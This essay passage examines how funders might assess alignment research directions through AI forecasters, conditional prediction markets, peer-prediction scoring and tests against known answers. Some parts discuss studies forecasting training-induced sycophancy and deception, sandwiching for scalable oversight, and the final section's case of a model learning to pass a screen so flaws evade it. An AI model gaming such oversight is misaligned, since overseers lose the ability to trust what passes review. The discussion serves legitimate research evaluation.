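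Current models do better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose changes to working solutions on eight machine learning tasks. Five models then predicted the score after each of 269 changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in results. The 49% corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, so if predictions and results are normally distributed, the idea it ranks highest achieves about 70% of the best idea's gain. All five models underestimated large effects.

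The 82% probably overstates how well a screen would work, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, whereas a funder sees only proposals that somebody hopes will work. Accuracy also varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5's forecasts explained 94% of the variation on one task and 39% on another, and a funder would not know in advance which kind of task a new proposal resembled.

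### Forecasts of alignment experiments

Training a model on data with a narrow flaw can make it misbehave much more broadly. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) posed thousands of yes-or-no questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a named failure, such as sycophancy or deception. The team measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions. The answer counted as "yes" only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift caused by harmless training data.

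The team tested forecasters on datasets and models that were absent from the training examples, including the five most capable models in the study. They measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. Seventeen frontier models scored between 48% and 65%, and the team's own system scored 80%. That system uses an AI agent to read the dataset and another model to score how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those scores with how common the failure is and how often the target model already shows it.

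The system's Brier score was 0.134. Chen and colleagues compare this with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, but the failures appeared in only about 22% of cases, so a constant forecast of 22% would score about 0.17, much closer to the system's score. GPT-5.6 Sol, forecasting from the same information, ranked the cases almost as well as the system did, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant 22% forecast. A funder could use such a model to rank proposals but should not rely on its probabilities.

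The multiple-choice questions made scoring easy but the results somewhat less relevant. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples, models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to those questions, but in longer conversations run by the auditing tool Petri, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The study also covered only one kind of training, on datasets of 1,000 examples.

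People can also misjudge the results of safety experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with a language model as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were generally closer than the experts. The median virologist predicted 30% and 40%. This was only one trial, but it is a reason to include practised forecasters as well as subject specialists.

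### Why benchmark forecasts may not carry over

Leaderboards provide thousands of clear labels to train on. Alignment research has no similar record of which directions turned out to be sound, only records of which ones experts preferred.

Most of the ideas in these studies also resemble earlier ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used over 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that giving a model knowledge from past research could improve its rankings more than switching models or adding reasoning. This should help with proposals that closely resemble past work, but a proposal about a new threat model may have no close precedent. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that frontier models correctly predicted only 14% to 26% of experimental outcomes, similar to the experts' 20%, and that the models' confidence was a poor indicator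 of their accuracy.

Alignment papers seem to vary in how predictable they are. *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* hid the follow-up experiments in four papers and asked seven models to guess what they were. Together, the models guessed all eight experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. This measures whether models can anticipate which experiments researchers ran, not whether they can predict the results. A commenter also questioned the small samples and an error in the check for whether models had memorised the papers.

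Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show that either is worth funding. In the invented pool described earlier, where 2% of proposals are sound, both members of a random pair are unsound 96% of the time, so even a forecaster who always picked the better one would usually pick an unsound proposal. This objection applies less to Wen and colleagues' unpublished ideas and to Bansal and colleagues' experiments, which compared each idea with an existing solution. But beating a baseline on a benchmark is much easier than justifying two years of work.

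Models have also become good at choosing experiments once someone has specified the problem. In *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), Opus 5.5 proposed experiments for a separate coding agent to run. It matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time, though the uncertainty was large. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, and they note that this choice may overstate progress. A funder choosing between alignment directions has neither easy verification nor quick feedback.

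### AI forecasters, superforecasters and long horizons

Predicting world events gives a broader measure of forecasting skill. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reviews early results on ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public about 0.121. The best models of the time scored about 0.122 with access to the crowd's forecast on market questions, and 0.136 without it.

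*AIA Forecaster* (November 2025), a paper by the developers of the AI system it tests, reports that the system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The paper also calls the benchmark relatively easy, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than demonstrating equal skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) concludes from earlier studies that larger models and special training have narrowed the gap to superforecasters but not closed it. It also cites a finding that frontier models were overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions. The comparisons it cites date from 2025 or earlier, so they may underrate current models. On this evidence, the best AI systems are close to superforecasters on some short-range questions, but it is too early to claim parity in general.

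There is much less evidence about forecasts several years ahead. A funder may need about a hundred answers to recognise a small difference in skill, and even if the forecaster answers every question at once, five-year questions take five years to resolve. By then, developers will have replaced an AI forecaster many times, and its successor may have different biases. Testing a model on past events would be quicker, but a five-year test today would need a model whose training data ended in 2021. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites work showing that telling a newer model to ignore what it has learned since a given date does not reproduce real ignorance.

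There are a few long-term records of how well people forecast. In one, Philip Tetlock, who studies expert judgement, and his colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that covered periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. It is risky to assume that alignment specialists have a similar advantage, because nuclear programmes develop slowly and have decades of history to learn from, whereas alignment directions concern systems that change within months.

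## Conditional markets for research bets that resolve late or never

Few people will work hard on a forecast if they have to wait until 2031 for a score. A market can pay them sooner, because anyone who spots an underpriced claim can buy it and sell once other traders notice too. The economist Robin Hanson proposed betting markets on scientific claims in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990; journal version 1995). He argued that academics win grants and jobs mainly by telling a good story, whether or not they turn out to be right, and that betting would reward those who are right.

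In one of his invented examples, a foundation wants to know whether the mass of the electron neutrino is above a certain value. It subsidises a market on the question instead of choosing a team. A laboratory spends about $300,000 measuring the mass. The market price implies a 4% chance of a high mass, but the measurement implies 0.1% at most. The laboratory bets against a high mass, publishes its result and sells its bets once other people are convinced, earning $400,000. The foundation never has to judge a proposal, and the laboratory earns its money without waiting for an official verdict.

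### What the price of a refundable bet means

A funder could apply this to a research direction with a contract that pays $1 if the direction passes a stated test by the end of 2031 and nothing if it fails. If the funder decides against the direction, traders get their money back. Setting aside interest and trading costs, a price of 50 cents means traders see a 50% chance of success *given that the funder pays for the work*. This can be very different from the chance of success that funding the direction would give it.

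Suppose a pilot study has a 30% chance of going well. The full project would succeed half the time after a good pilot and a tenth of the time after a bad one, and the funder will pay for it only after a good pilot. Buyers get a refund whenever the pilot goes badly, so their bets count only when the chance of success is 50%, and the contract sells for 50 cents. If the funder skipped the pilot and paid for the project regardless, it would succeed with probability

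0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

The price is a correct forecast for projects that get past the pilot, but it misleads a funder who wants to save time by starting the full project today. It can also rank directions wrongly. A rival with a 30% chance of success and no pilot would rank lower at 30 cents, even though it is the better choice for anyone who has to commit now.

Even 22% overstates the effect of funding, because somebody else might do the work anyway. If the direction would pass the test 5% of the time without this funder's money, the money adds 17 percentage points. The funder could estimate the 5% with a second market that refunds buyers if the direction is funded. But those bets would count only after bad pilots, so that price would be biased too.

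### Correlation, causation and two coins

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that prices in conditional markets generally reflect correlation as well as causation. (Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to make government decisions with such markets.) People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but largely because they tend to be richer, thinner and healthier in other ways. The price of a bet on someone's survival that counts only if they have high vitamin D should reflect those differences, even if the vitamin does nothing. Likewise, a funder's decision to support a direction may signal that the funder has seen encouraging results in private. The blogger Anders_H had already made the general argument in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

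Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts that pay out on heads for each coin. The coin with the higher price when trading ends is flipped, and buyers of the other get refunds. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but contracts on coin B are worth more if traders might learn which way it lands before trading ends. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. When someone ran this market on the forecasting site Manifold, with the truth about coin B due 24 hours before the close, traders pushed coin B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

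Hanson accepts that such prices are biased. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he replies that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before someone decides. A decision maker can avoid this by letting insiders trade and announcing the decision just before making it. In the Manifold market, the closing prices were fine because everybody knew the truth about coin B by then.

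A harder version leaves the closing time to chance. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. Half the time, trading ends first, and coin B gets flipped if it has the higher price. The other half of the time, it gets flipped only if it always lands heads. Its contracts therefore count 79.5% of the time and pay out 59% of the time, so they are worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. By the same reasoning, coin B would still be priced above coin A if its chance of heads were only 43%.

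When the decision date is uncertain, Hanson proposes holding a separate market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In the pilot example, the funder would first run a market on paying for the full project immediately, rejecting it, or waiting for the pilot. Contracts on immediate funding would sell for 22 cents, because no pilot result could arrive before that decision. In a new market after the pilot, contracts on funding the project would sell for 50 or 10 cents, depending on the result.

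The two sides agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how easily a decision maker can avoid the problem. Hanson's blog post *Decision Selection Bias* presents simple cases in which the bias rarely changes which option looks best. The problem is worse in research funding than in most settings, because funders often run pilots and know things they can't publish. But funders also set their own schedules, so they could easily close the market, decide within the hour and promise to use no later information.

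Dynomight doubts that putting the market fully in charge would solve the problem, because the final price contains information that each trader lacks when bidding. One commenter replied that this argument works only for bids too low to get an option chosen. If a bid might get the option chosen, the buyer can no longer count on a refund when the option is bad. On this view, the market could still pick the right winner but give unreliable prices for options unlikely to be chosen. That would be fine for a funder who can support only one direction, but not for one who wants to know which rejected directions deserve a second look. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat their prices like observational statistics.

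### Why a trader might lie

Traders can also profit by deliberately misleading the funder. Suppose the market gives direction A a 60% chance of success and direction B an 80% chance. A trader agrees about B but has good reason to think that A's chance is 70%. She can earn money only by correcting A's price, and that bet will count only if the funder chooses A. So she buys A until its price reaches 70% and sells B until its price falls below 70%. The funder then picks A, and her bet on A counts. The exchange cancels her bets on B, so she loses no money by mispricing it.

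This example is adapted from one about hiring in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues. They credit Othman and Sandholm with first formalising the problem in 2010 and showing that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for every trader.

Chen and Kash's team prove that the decision maker, here the funder, has to give every option some chance of selection. The market then divides each trader's score on the chosen option by the probability that the funder would choose it. If that probability is *d* and the ordinary score is *s*, the trader's expected reward is *d* × *s*/*d* = *s*. This doesn't depend on which option the funder favours, so the trader gains nothing by changing the decision.

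A funder with 20 directions might take the one with the highest price 95% of the time and draw one of the 20 at random the other 5%. The favourite then has a 95.25% chance of selection, so the market multiplies scores on it by about 1.05. Each of the others has a 0.25% chance (5%/20) and a multiplier of 400. A correction to one of those that would ordinarily earn a trader $50 earns $20,000 if the funder draws that direction, and nothing otherwise.

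Under this scheme, the funder supports a direction other than the favourite in nearly 5% of rounds and needs much larger reserves. A market that could ordinarily lose $1,000 on a direction could now lose $400,000. Chen and Kash's team show that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest chance of selection approaches zero. The proof also assumes that traders care only about average winnings, whereas most people would rather have a certain $50 than a 1 in 400 chance of $20,000. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a scheme by trading contracts instead of scoring reported probabilities. The expected payoffs are the same, but the spread of actual payoffs may differ.

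Hanson's cheaper alternative is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals the market would otherwise approve. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without funding, but acknowledges that estimates of what happens with funding could still be biased. It also doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because directions the market ranks low still have no chance of selection.

### Waiting ten years for a payout

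If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract with a 22% chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth 0.22/1.05¹⁰ today, or about 13.5 cents. Someone who mistook this price for a probability would be far too pessimistic. Comparing prices for tests on different dates would also be misleading. A $1 contract on a direction with a 15% chance of passing a test in two years would sell for 13.6 cents, about the same as the ten-year contract with a 22% chance of paying.

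Hanson's solution is to let the stakes earn a return. Instead of a dollar, the exchange could take a share in an investment fund and split it into two contracts, one that pays the whole share if the direction passes the test and one that pays it if the direction fails. The winner also gets the fund's growth over the ten years. The first contract should then sell for 22% of a share, however long the wait.

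This corrects the price, but forecasting still earns traders little. A trader who thinks the true chance is 25% can expect to make 14% by buying at 22%, or about 1.3% a year above the fund's normal return. If the funder has only a 5% chance of choosing the direction, the expected gain falls to 0.7% of the stake. Few people would spend a week reading about an obscure alignment method for that, unless the funder added a large subsidy.

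Traders can sell a contract before it pays out. As Hanson points out, people of fifty buy bonds that mature in forty years because they can sell them at any time. He estimates that the price of a contract on a typical ten-year question would move about as much from day to day as a stock price. But on slower questions, less news arrives each year, so traders gain less by trading on it. A trader with enough money could also hold the price at the wrong level until the others gave up.

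Milestone contracts let traders earn some of their reward early. Suppose traders think the scaffold study has a 40% chance of reaches its 2027 milestone. They also think its research direction has a 40% chance of passing the 2031 test if the study reaches the milestone, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The 2031 contract should then be worth 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 22 cents before interest. When the milestone result arrives, the price should rise to 40 cents or fall to 10, and anyone who predicted the result can take a profit four years early. However, nobody learns until 2031 whether 40% and 10% were good estimates. If traders wrongly believe that the milestone matters, people will profit in 2027 from correctly predicting something irrelevant.

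Sometimes the cost of a verdict is a bigger obstacle than the delay. Hanson suggests an *audit lottery*, in which the exchange gambles the stakes to pay for judging. For example, a market holds $10 and may spend only a tenth of it on judging, but a judge charges $5. The exchange bets the $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, a tenth of the $50 covers the judge's fee. If it loses, all the contracts become worthless and nobody needs a verdict. On average, the traders' incentives stay the same.

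A funder with 100 finished projects could similarly send five of them, chosen at random, to an expert panel and multiply the payouts on those five by 20. At $20,000 per review, this would cost $100,000 instead of $2 million. But if the funder also chose some directions at random, as in the earlier scheme, the two multipliers would compound. A long shot would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of being both selected and audited, so its bets would need a multiplier of 8,000. Auditing also wouldn't make a result due in 2031 available any sooner.

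### Scoring people when no answer arrives

Some questions about alignment may never have an answer everyone accepts, such as how much a research direction reduced the risk from systems that nobody built. Several methods need no outcome because they score people's answers against each other.

In *Bayesian truth serum*, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn a reward for accurate predictions and a bonus if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of researchers call a direction unsound and the typical prediction was 15%, those 30% get the bonus. The theory is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A researcher with doubts therefore expects doubts to be more common than her colleagues would predict, which gives her a reason to admit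 them. But the method rewards honest opinions whether or not they are correct. If most of the field learned the same false theory from the same papers, people who honestly repeat it could earn the bonus.

In *reciprocal scoring*, two groups of forecasters work without communicating, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this method in a randomised experiment. Forecasters who used it were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters used it to estimate how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

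A forecaster could exploit this method by guessing what a lazy opponent would say. If everyone expects everyone else to answer "zero", then answering "zero" scores best. Karger and colleagues argue that people with strong records will expect serious work from each other, so their best guess about the other group's answer will be their best guess about the truth. That is plausible for pandemics and elections, where superforecasters have such records, but less convincing for alignment, where nobody has a long record on the questions that matter.

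The method also discourages people from using information that the other group may lack. Karger and colleagues address this with large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. A narrow alignment topic might have only five qualified people for each team, and the chance that all five miss the fact is 59%.

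Shared error is a more serious problem. Suppose the true chance is 22% but both groups rely on the same mistaken paper and settle on 50%. A forecaster who sees the mistake will lose points by saying 22%, because her score depends on the other group's estimate. Using AI forecasters could make this worse, since two groups of copies of one model would probably agree closely and earn excellent scores even when they were wrong.

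One advantage of reciprocal scoring over a conditional market is that the funder can ask about cause and effect directly, because it doesn't need an outcome and so doesn't need refunds. Karger and colleagues, for example, ask what would happen if someone put a policy into effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. In the pilot example, forecasters would have no reason to answer 50% when they believed 22%.

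Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed a *self-resolving market* in 2023. Traders take turns reporting probabilities, and the market may end at random after each report. When it ends, it pays nearly all of them according to how well their reports predicted the final one. The last trader has seen everyone else's reports and has some information of her own, so her probability is the best available substitute for the truth. This works well if the information is spread among the traders and each report reveals some of it. If they all start from the same false assumption, the last trader probably shares it, and the market will pay the others for agreeing with her.

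### What the trials found

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports encouraging results from an experiment with random audits. Nineteen forecasters predicted what an independent researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. She then spent six hours on eight of the claims, chosen at random. The forecasters didn't know which claims she would check, so they had a reason to work on all of them.

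Their average forecast scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it a 5% chance. Forecasters hired through a website for online tasks did no better than that, though they hadn't known who would judge the claims. Van Nostrand had read the forecasters' sources and models, with their opinions removed, before she reached her conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were trying to predict. Because the project covered only eight claims and had no proper controls, the team called it an exploration rather than an experiment.

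The forecasts also cost about 20% more per claim than asking Van Nostrand. A funder would therefore gain from this method only if the expert had no more time available or the forecasts became cheaper. Fewer forecasts would probably have been enough here, since most of the benefit came from the first two predictions on each claim. But the forecasters had to match only 45 minutes of one person's research. Predicting what a panel will think of an alignment direction in five years would be much harder.

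Markets have mostly been used for questions that resolve sooner. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) reports that economists in Stockholm, inspired partly by Hanson's paper, set up a market on which psychology studies would fail to replicate. The question suited a market well because a large project was already repeating such studies, so traders would soon learn who was right.

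In another Manifold trial, traders played rock-paper-scissors against one opponent. Before each round, they bet on which move would give them the best chance of winning the match, and their side played the move with the highest price. The traders won 4–3, but choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time.

Forecasters have also tried to estimate the value of research proposals directly. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* mentions a pilot by the forecasting site Metaculus and the Federation of American Scientists, in which the proposals contained too little detail on methods, research plans and preliminary work. None of these trials used alignment research directions or ran for several years, so nobody yet knows how accurate such a market would be.

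### Thin trading and manipulation

A market on a single alignment direction would have few traders, so each trade could move the price a lot. Hanson suggests that a funder pay for an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell. He thinks even a market with $100 at stake is useful, because it makes opinions visible and gives people a reason to be honest. But *Predicting Decisions and Their Effects* points out that small gaps between conditional markets can easily be noise, as could be the case if two directions sell for 22 and 23 cents. The post adds that when a decision has little effect on the outcome, a subsidy mostly rewards people for studying everything else that affects the outcome. Traders betting on whether developers will hide their monitors well by 2031, with and without a grant for the scaffold study, would learn far more by following the developers than by reading the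 proposal.

Manipulating a small market can also be cheap. For example, an automated trader might open a direction's market at 50% with a maximum loss of $10,000, and honest traders might then move the price to 22%, the correct probability. Under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, a proposer who pushes the price back up to 50% will gain about $11,800 if the direction passes its test and lose about $6,400 if it fails. Her expected loss is about $2,400, which is worth paying if the higher price wins her a grant of several hundred thousand dollars. If she doesn't get the grant, she gets her money back. She could also push down the prices of rival directions, and would get that money back if they weren't funded.

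Hanson replies that a manipulator offers easy profits to anyone who knows better. In one of his stories, a food company considers using its cash to hide evidence that peanut butter is deadly, but gives up because informed investors would keep taking its money. This should work if enough people are watching. According to the Manifold article, however, manipulators can keep earning money elsewhere to cover their losses, and the article mentions a study on Manifold that supports this concern. A theoretical paper, *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, finds that manipulation is less of a problem when everyone knows for certain that a trader has a stake in the decision. A funder could therefore require proposers and their colleagues to trade under their own names, though it might struggle to catch those who used a friend's account.

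*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists ways a proposer can raise a proposal's market price without creating matching value. It concludes that human reviewers still have to decide which proposals the market may consider. For research directions, they would also have to check the test that decides the payout. If a useless method could pass that test, traders might correctly give it a 90% chance of passing.

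## Testing a screen on cases whose answers are known

A funder can learn something about a screen's accuracy without waiting until 2031. Many research questions already have answers, so the funder can hide those answers from the judge, run the screen and count its mistakes. The test cases can be questions that experts can settle but the judge can't, newly finished research, proposals with a planted flaw, or old alignment ideas whose outcomes are now known. It is harder to decide how far the score applies to proposals whose answers nobody knows.

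### Judges who know less than the experts

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Researchers then try to help the less capable group reach the more capable group's judgements. This design became known as *sandwiching*. Cotra's main example was health advice, a subject on which GPT-3 seemed to have more knowledge than the strangers someone might ask on Reddit.

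Bowman and colleagues tried the design on two hard question-answering tasks in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People conversed with a language model to draw out its knowledge, which worked imperfectly but "surprisingly well". The debates in which judges couldn't read the story follow a similar plan, since anyone who reads the story can check the answer.

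To test a screen this way, a funder could collect claims from proposals that specialists agree are true or false, such as the claim that a monitor could see a particular file. Suppose individual specialists match the consensus on 90% of the claims, newcomers on 55%, and newcomers with an AI critic on 70%. The critic then closes 15 points of the 35-point gap between newcomers and specialists, or 43%.

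One commenter on Cotra's essay suggested creating the less capable group by giving experts too little time or withholding some of the facts. This is convenient, but it could make the assistant look more useful than it is, because a hurried expert may still recognise a good point from the assistant that a newcomer might miss. Cotra also agreed with a commenter that the experts should not be involved in training the model, because no such experts will exist for the real problem.

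Even a clean result covers only questions that experts can answer. Cotra argued that if similar tools work in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect them to fail once a model becomes slightly better than the best people. This argument is reasonable for small steps beyond human ability, but it doesn't help when the experts share a mistake, because the test then counts the mistake as the right answer. Cotra was also very uncertain whether such work would help with a model that behaves well only during training.

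### Research finished after the training data ended

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends, because the model can't have memorised the results. They would give agents and people the notes and code from a finished project and compare how well each continues the work. They would also ask non-experts to reproduce the correct results with agents' help, under different review methods. Using weaker models with older training data would make more finished projects available, but the funder would then be testing a weaker judge than the one it plans to use.

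*ForeSci* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind for AI research. A model receives only papers from before a chosen date, with no web search, and must do tasks such as ranking possible research directions. Later papers provide the answers, but they show what researchers went on to do, which may not have been sound.

The difference affects how to read a result in *HindSight* (2026), which gives an idea a high score if it closely matches influential later papers and zero if it matches nothing. The more novel a model judged an idea to be, the less likely it was to match a real paper (a correlation of −0.29). *HindSight* concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that sound novel. But a truly original idea is also less likely to appear in someone else's paper, so the scoring method may explain part of the correlation.

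*IdeaTaste* offers some evidence that a proposal is more likely to be good if it matches a human paper. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature up to the end of 2025, with papers from 2026. In the blinded expert review, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. The experts didn't find a collection of neglected good ideas among them, though this may only reflect tastes the experts share with the field.

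### Agents working on unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a *shadow evaluation*, in which an AI agent works on a paper's central question and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. They used two papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and further computing credits.

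The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so a screen based only on the opening plans might well have passed both. The agents then abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

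AI reviewers seemed to do better than the agents they were reviewing. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made. But it listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't establish the reviewer's accuracy, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

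Two questions are too few to establish a success rate. If agents could answer half of all such questions, they would still fail both in a quarter of two-question studies. The logs are more informative than the count because they show how each project went wrong. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced many of the same problems, so the original software is unlikely to be the main cause, but the sample is still only two questions.

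The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Bias probably doesn't explain the verdicts, since many of the criticisms were specific and the agents' own reviewer had made similar ones. Kirgis and colleagues also mention a concurrent study in the natural sciences in which experts compare AI-written papers with published ones. Published papers are easier to obtain, but an agent may already have read them.

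A funder could use the same arrangement to test a screen. The funder would ask research groups for the original plans of projects whose results are known but unpublished, and have the screen predict which ones worked. The groups would need to include abandoned projects, which published papers mostly leave out, because without them the funder couldn't measure how often the screen passes an unsound plan.

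### Planted flaws

A funder could also plant flaws in proposals, much as the benchmarks for AI critics use papers with planted errors. In the scaffold study, for example, the funder could edit the plan so that the attackers who know the exact settings also use a stronger model than the other attackers. Any difference between the groups might then come from the model rather than from knowing the settings. The funder could show some judges the edited plan and others the original to measure both missed flaws and false alarms.

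Zubeldia and colleagues spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, so that no copy contained an unrealistic number. They made some errors subtle, some clear and some blatant, and most systems caught more of the blatant ones. If a screen doesn't flag serious flaws more often than minor ones, it is probably reacting to something other than the flaws.

The score depends heavily on how hard the planted flaws are to catch. Litvak found his first set useless as a test because the models caught the flaws so easily. He then planted subtler errors, and his best system caught 71% of them, which reflects his choice of errors as well as the system's ability. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified only 39.1% of 713 planted errors that undermine a paper's key claims, even with ten guesses.

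A screen's results on planted flaws can be compared with those of human reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes an experiment in which reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read three papers, each with nine major planted errors. More than 400 reviewers read each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine errors. A screen that misses a third of planted flaws may therefore be better than the reviewers it would replace.

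Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Litvak chose his errors evenly from many categories, but some categories may be far more common in real papers. He considers correcting for this by using how often reviewers catch planted errors in each category. If they catch 10% of the planted errors in one category and find three such errors in real papers, those papers probably contain about thirty. The calculation fails for any category that reviewers never catch, which is the kind a funder most needs to know about.

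### Old ideas and remembered answers

A funder who shows a current model old alignment proposals, such as utility indifference or contrast-consistent search, and asks for objections may only be testing its memory. The model was probably trained on the objections that people eventually raised.

Telling the model to forget doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, some resolved before the models' training data ended and some after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

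The later questions might have been harder, so the team compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have known the answers to. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Models trained specifically to reason made slightly fewer references to later events in their explanations but had larger gaps.

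Memory doesn't always matter this much. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) tested an automated reviewer on conference decisions. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, was 69% for years that its training data might have covered and 66% for the following year. But most conference decisions attract little discussion, while researchers have written about the best-known alignment ideas for years, so memory may matter more when a screen is tested on those ideas. In Li and Wang's study, the instruction to forget closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and Wang attribute the difference to heavier coverage of political events.

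A funder could disguise an old idea and discard any case in which the model still identifies it. That would remove the cases where the disguise obviously failed, but a model might still reproduce an objection from its training data without naming the source. Old ideas are probably more useful for testing people who are new to the field. But the seven cases described earlier all ran into serious trouble, so even in that test, a judge who rejected everything would seem right every time.

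### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a screen is right about 40 of 50 known cases. If *p* is the observed accuracy, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here the interval runs from 67% to 89%. A competing screen that classifies 36 cases correctly has an interval from 58% to 83%, so the test hardly helps the funder choose between the two.

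Running both screens on the same cases helps, because the funder can look only at the cases where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on twelve cases, and the better-scoring screen is right on eight of them and the other on four. Two equally good screens would split twelve disagreements at least this unevenly about 39% of the time. If the same pattern continued, the funder would need about 290 cases in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

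Real comparisons have the same problem. On Nguyen and colleagues' pairs of stronger and weaker papers, GPT-5.5 scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74%, with overlapping intervals of 73–91% and 63–84%. The ranking can also change with the subject. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 71% of the errors and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 led by 81% to 77%, which could easily be due to chance.

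It also takes many cases to establish that a screen has a low false-positive rate. In the invented pool, a screen like the breaker needs a false-positive rate below about 2% for most of what it passes to be sound. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to reject about 150 unsound cases in a row. If it were tested on only 25 unsound cases and rejected them all, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 11%.

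### Flaws selected to pass the screen

A large, fair test of a screen can still give the wrong answer if the test cases contain ordinary human mistakes but the proposals to be screened come from a model that has learned to pass the screen. Suppose 90% of unsound drafts have a flaw that the screen always catches and the other 10% have one that it never catches. In a test on randomly chosen drafts, the screen catches 90% of the unsound ones. But if a developer uses the screen while writing and discards whatever it rejects, the unsound drafts that reach the funder all have the flaw it never catches. The funder's use of the same screen then catches none of them, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone.

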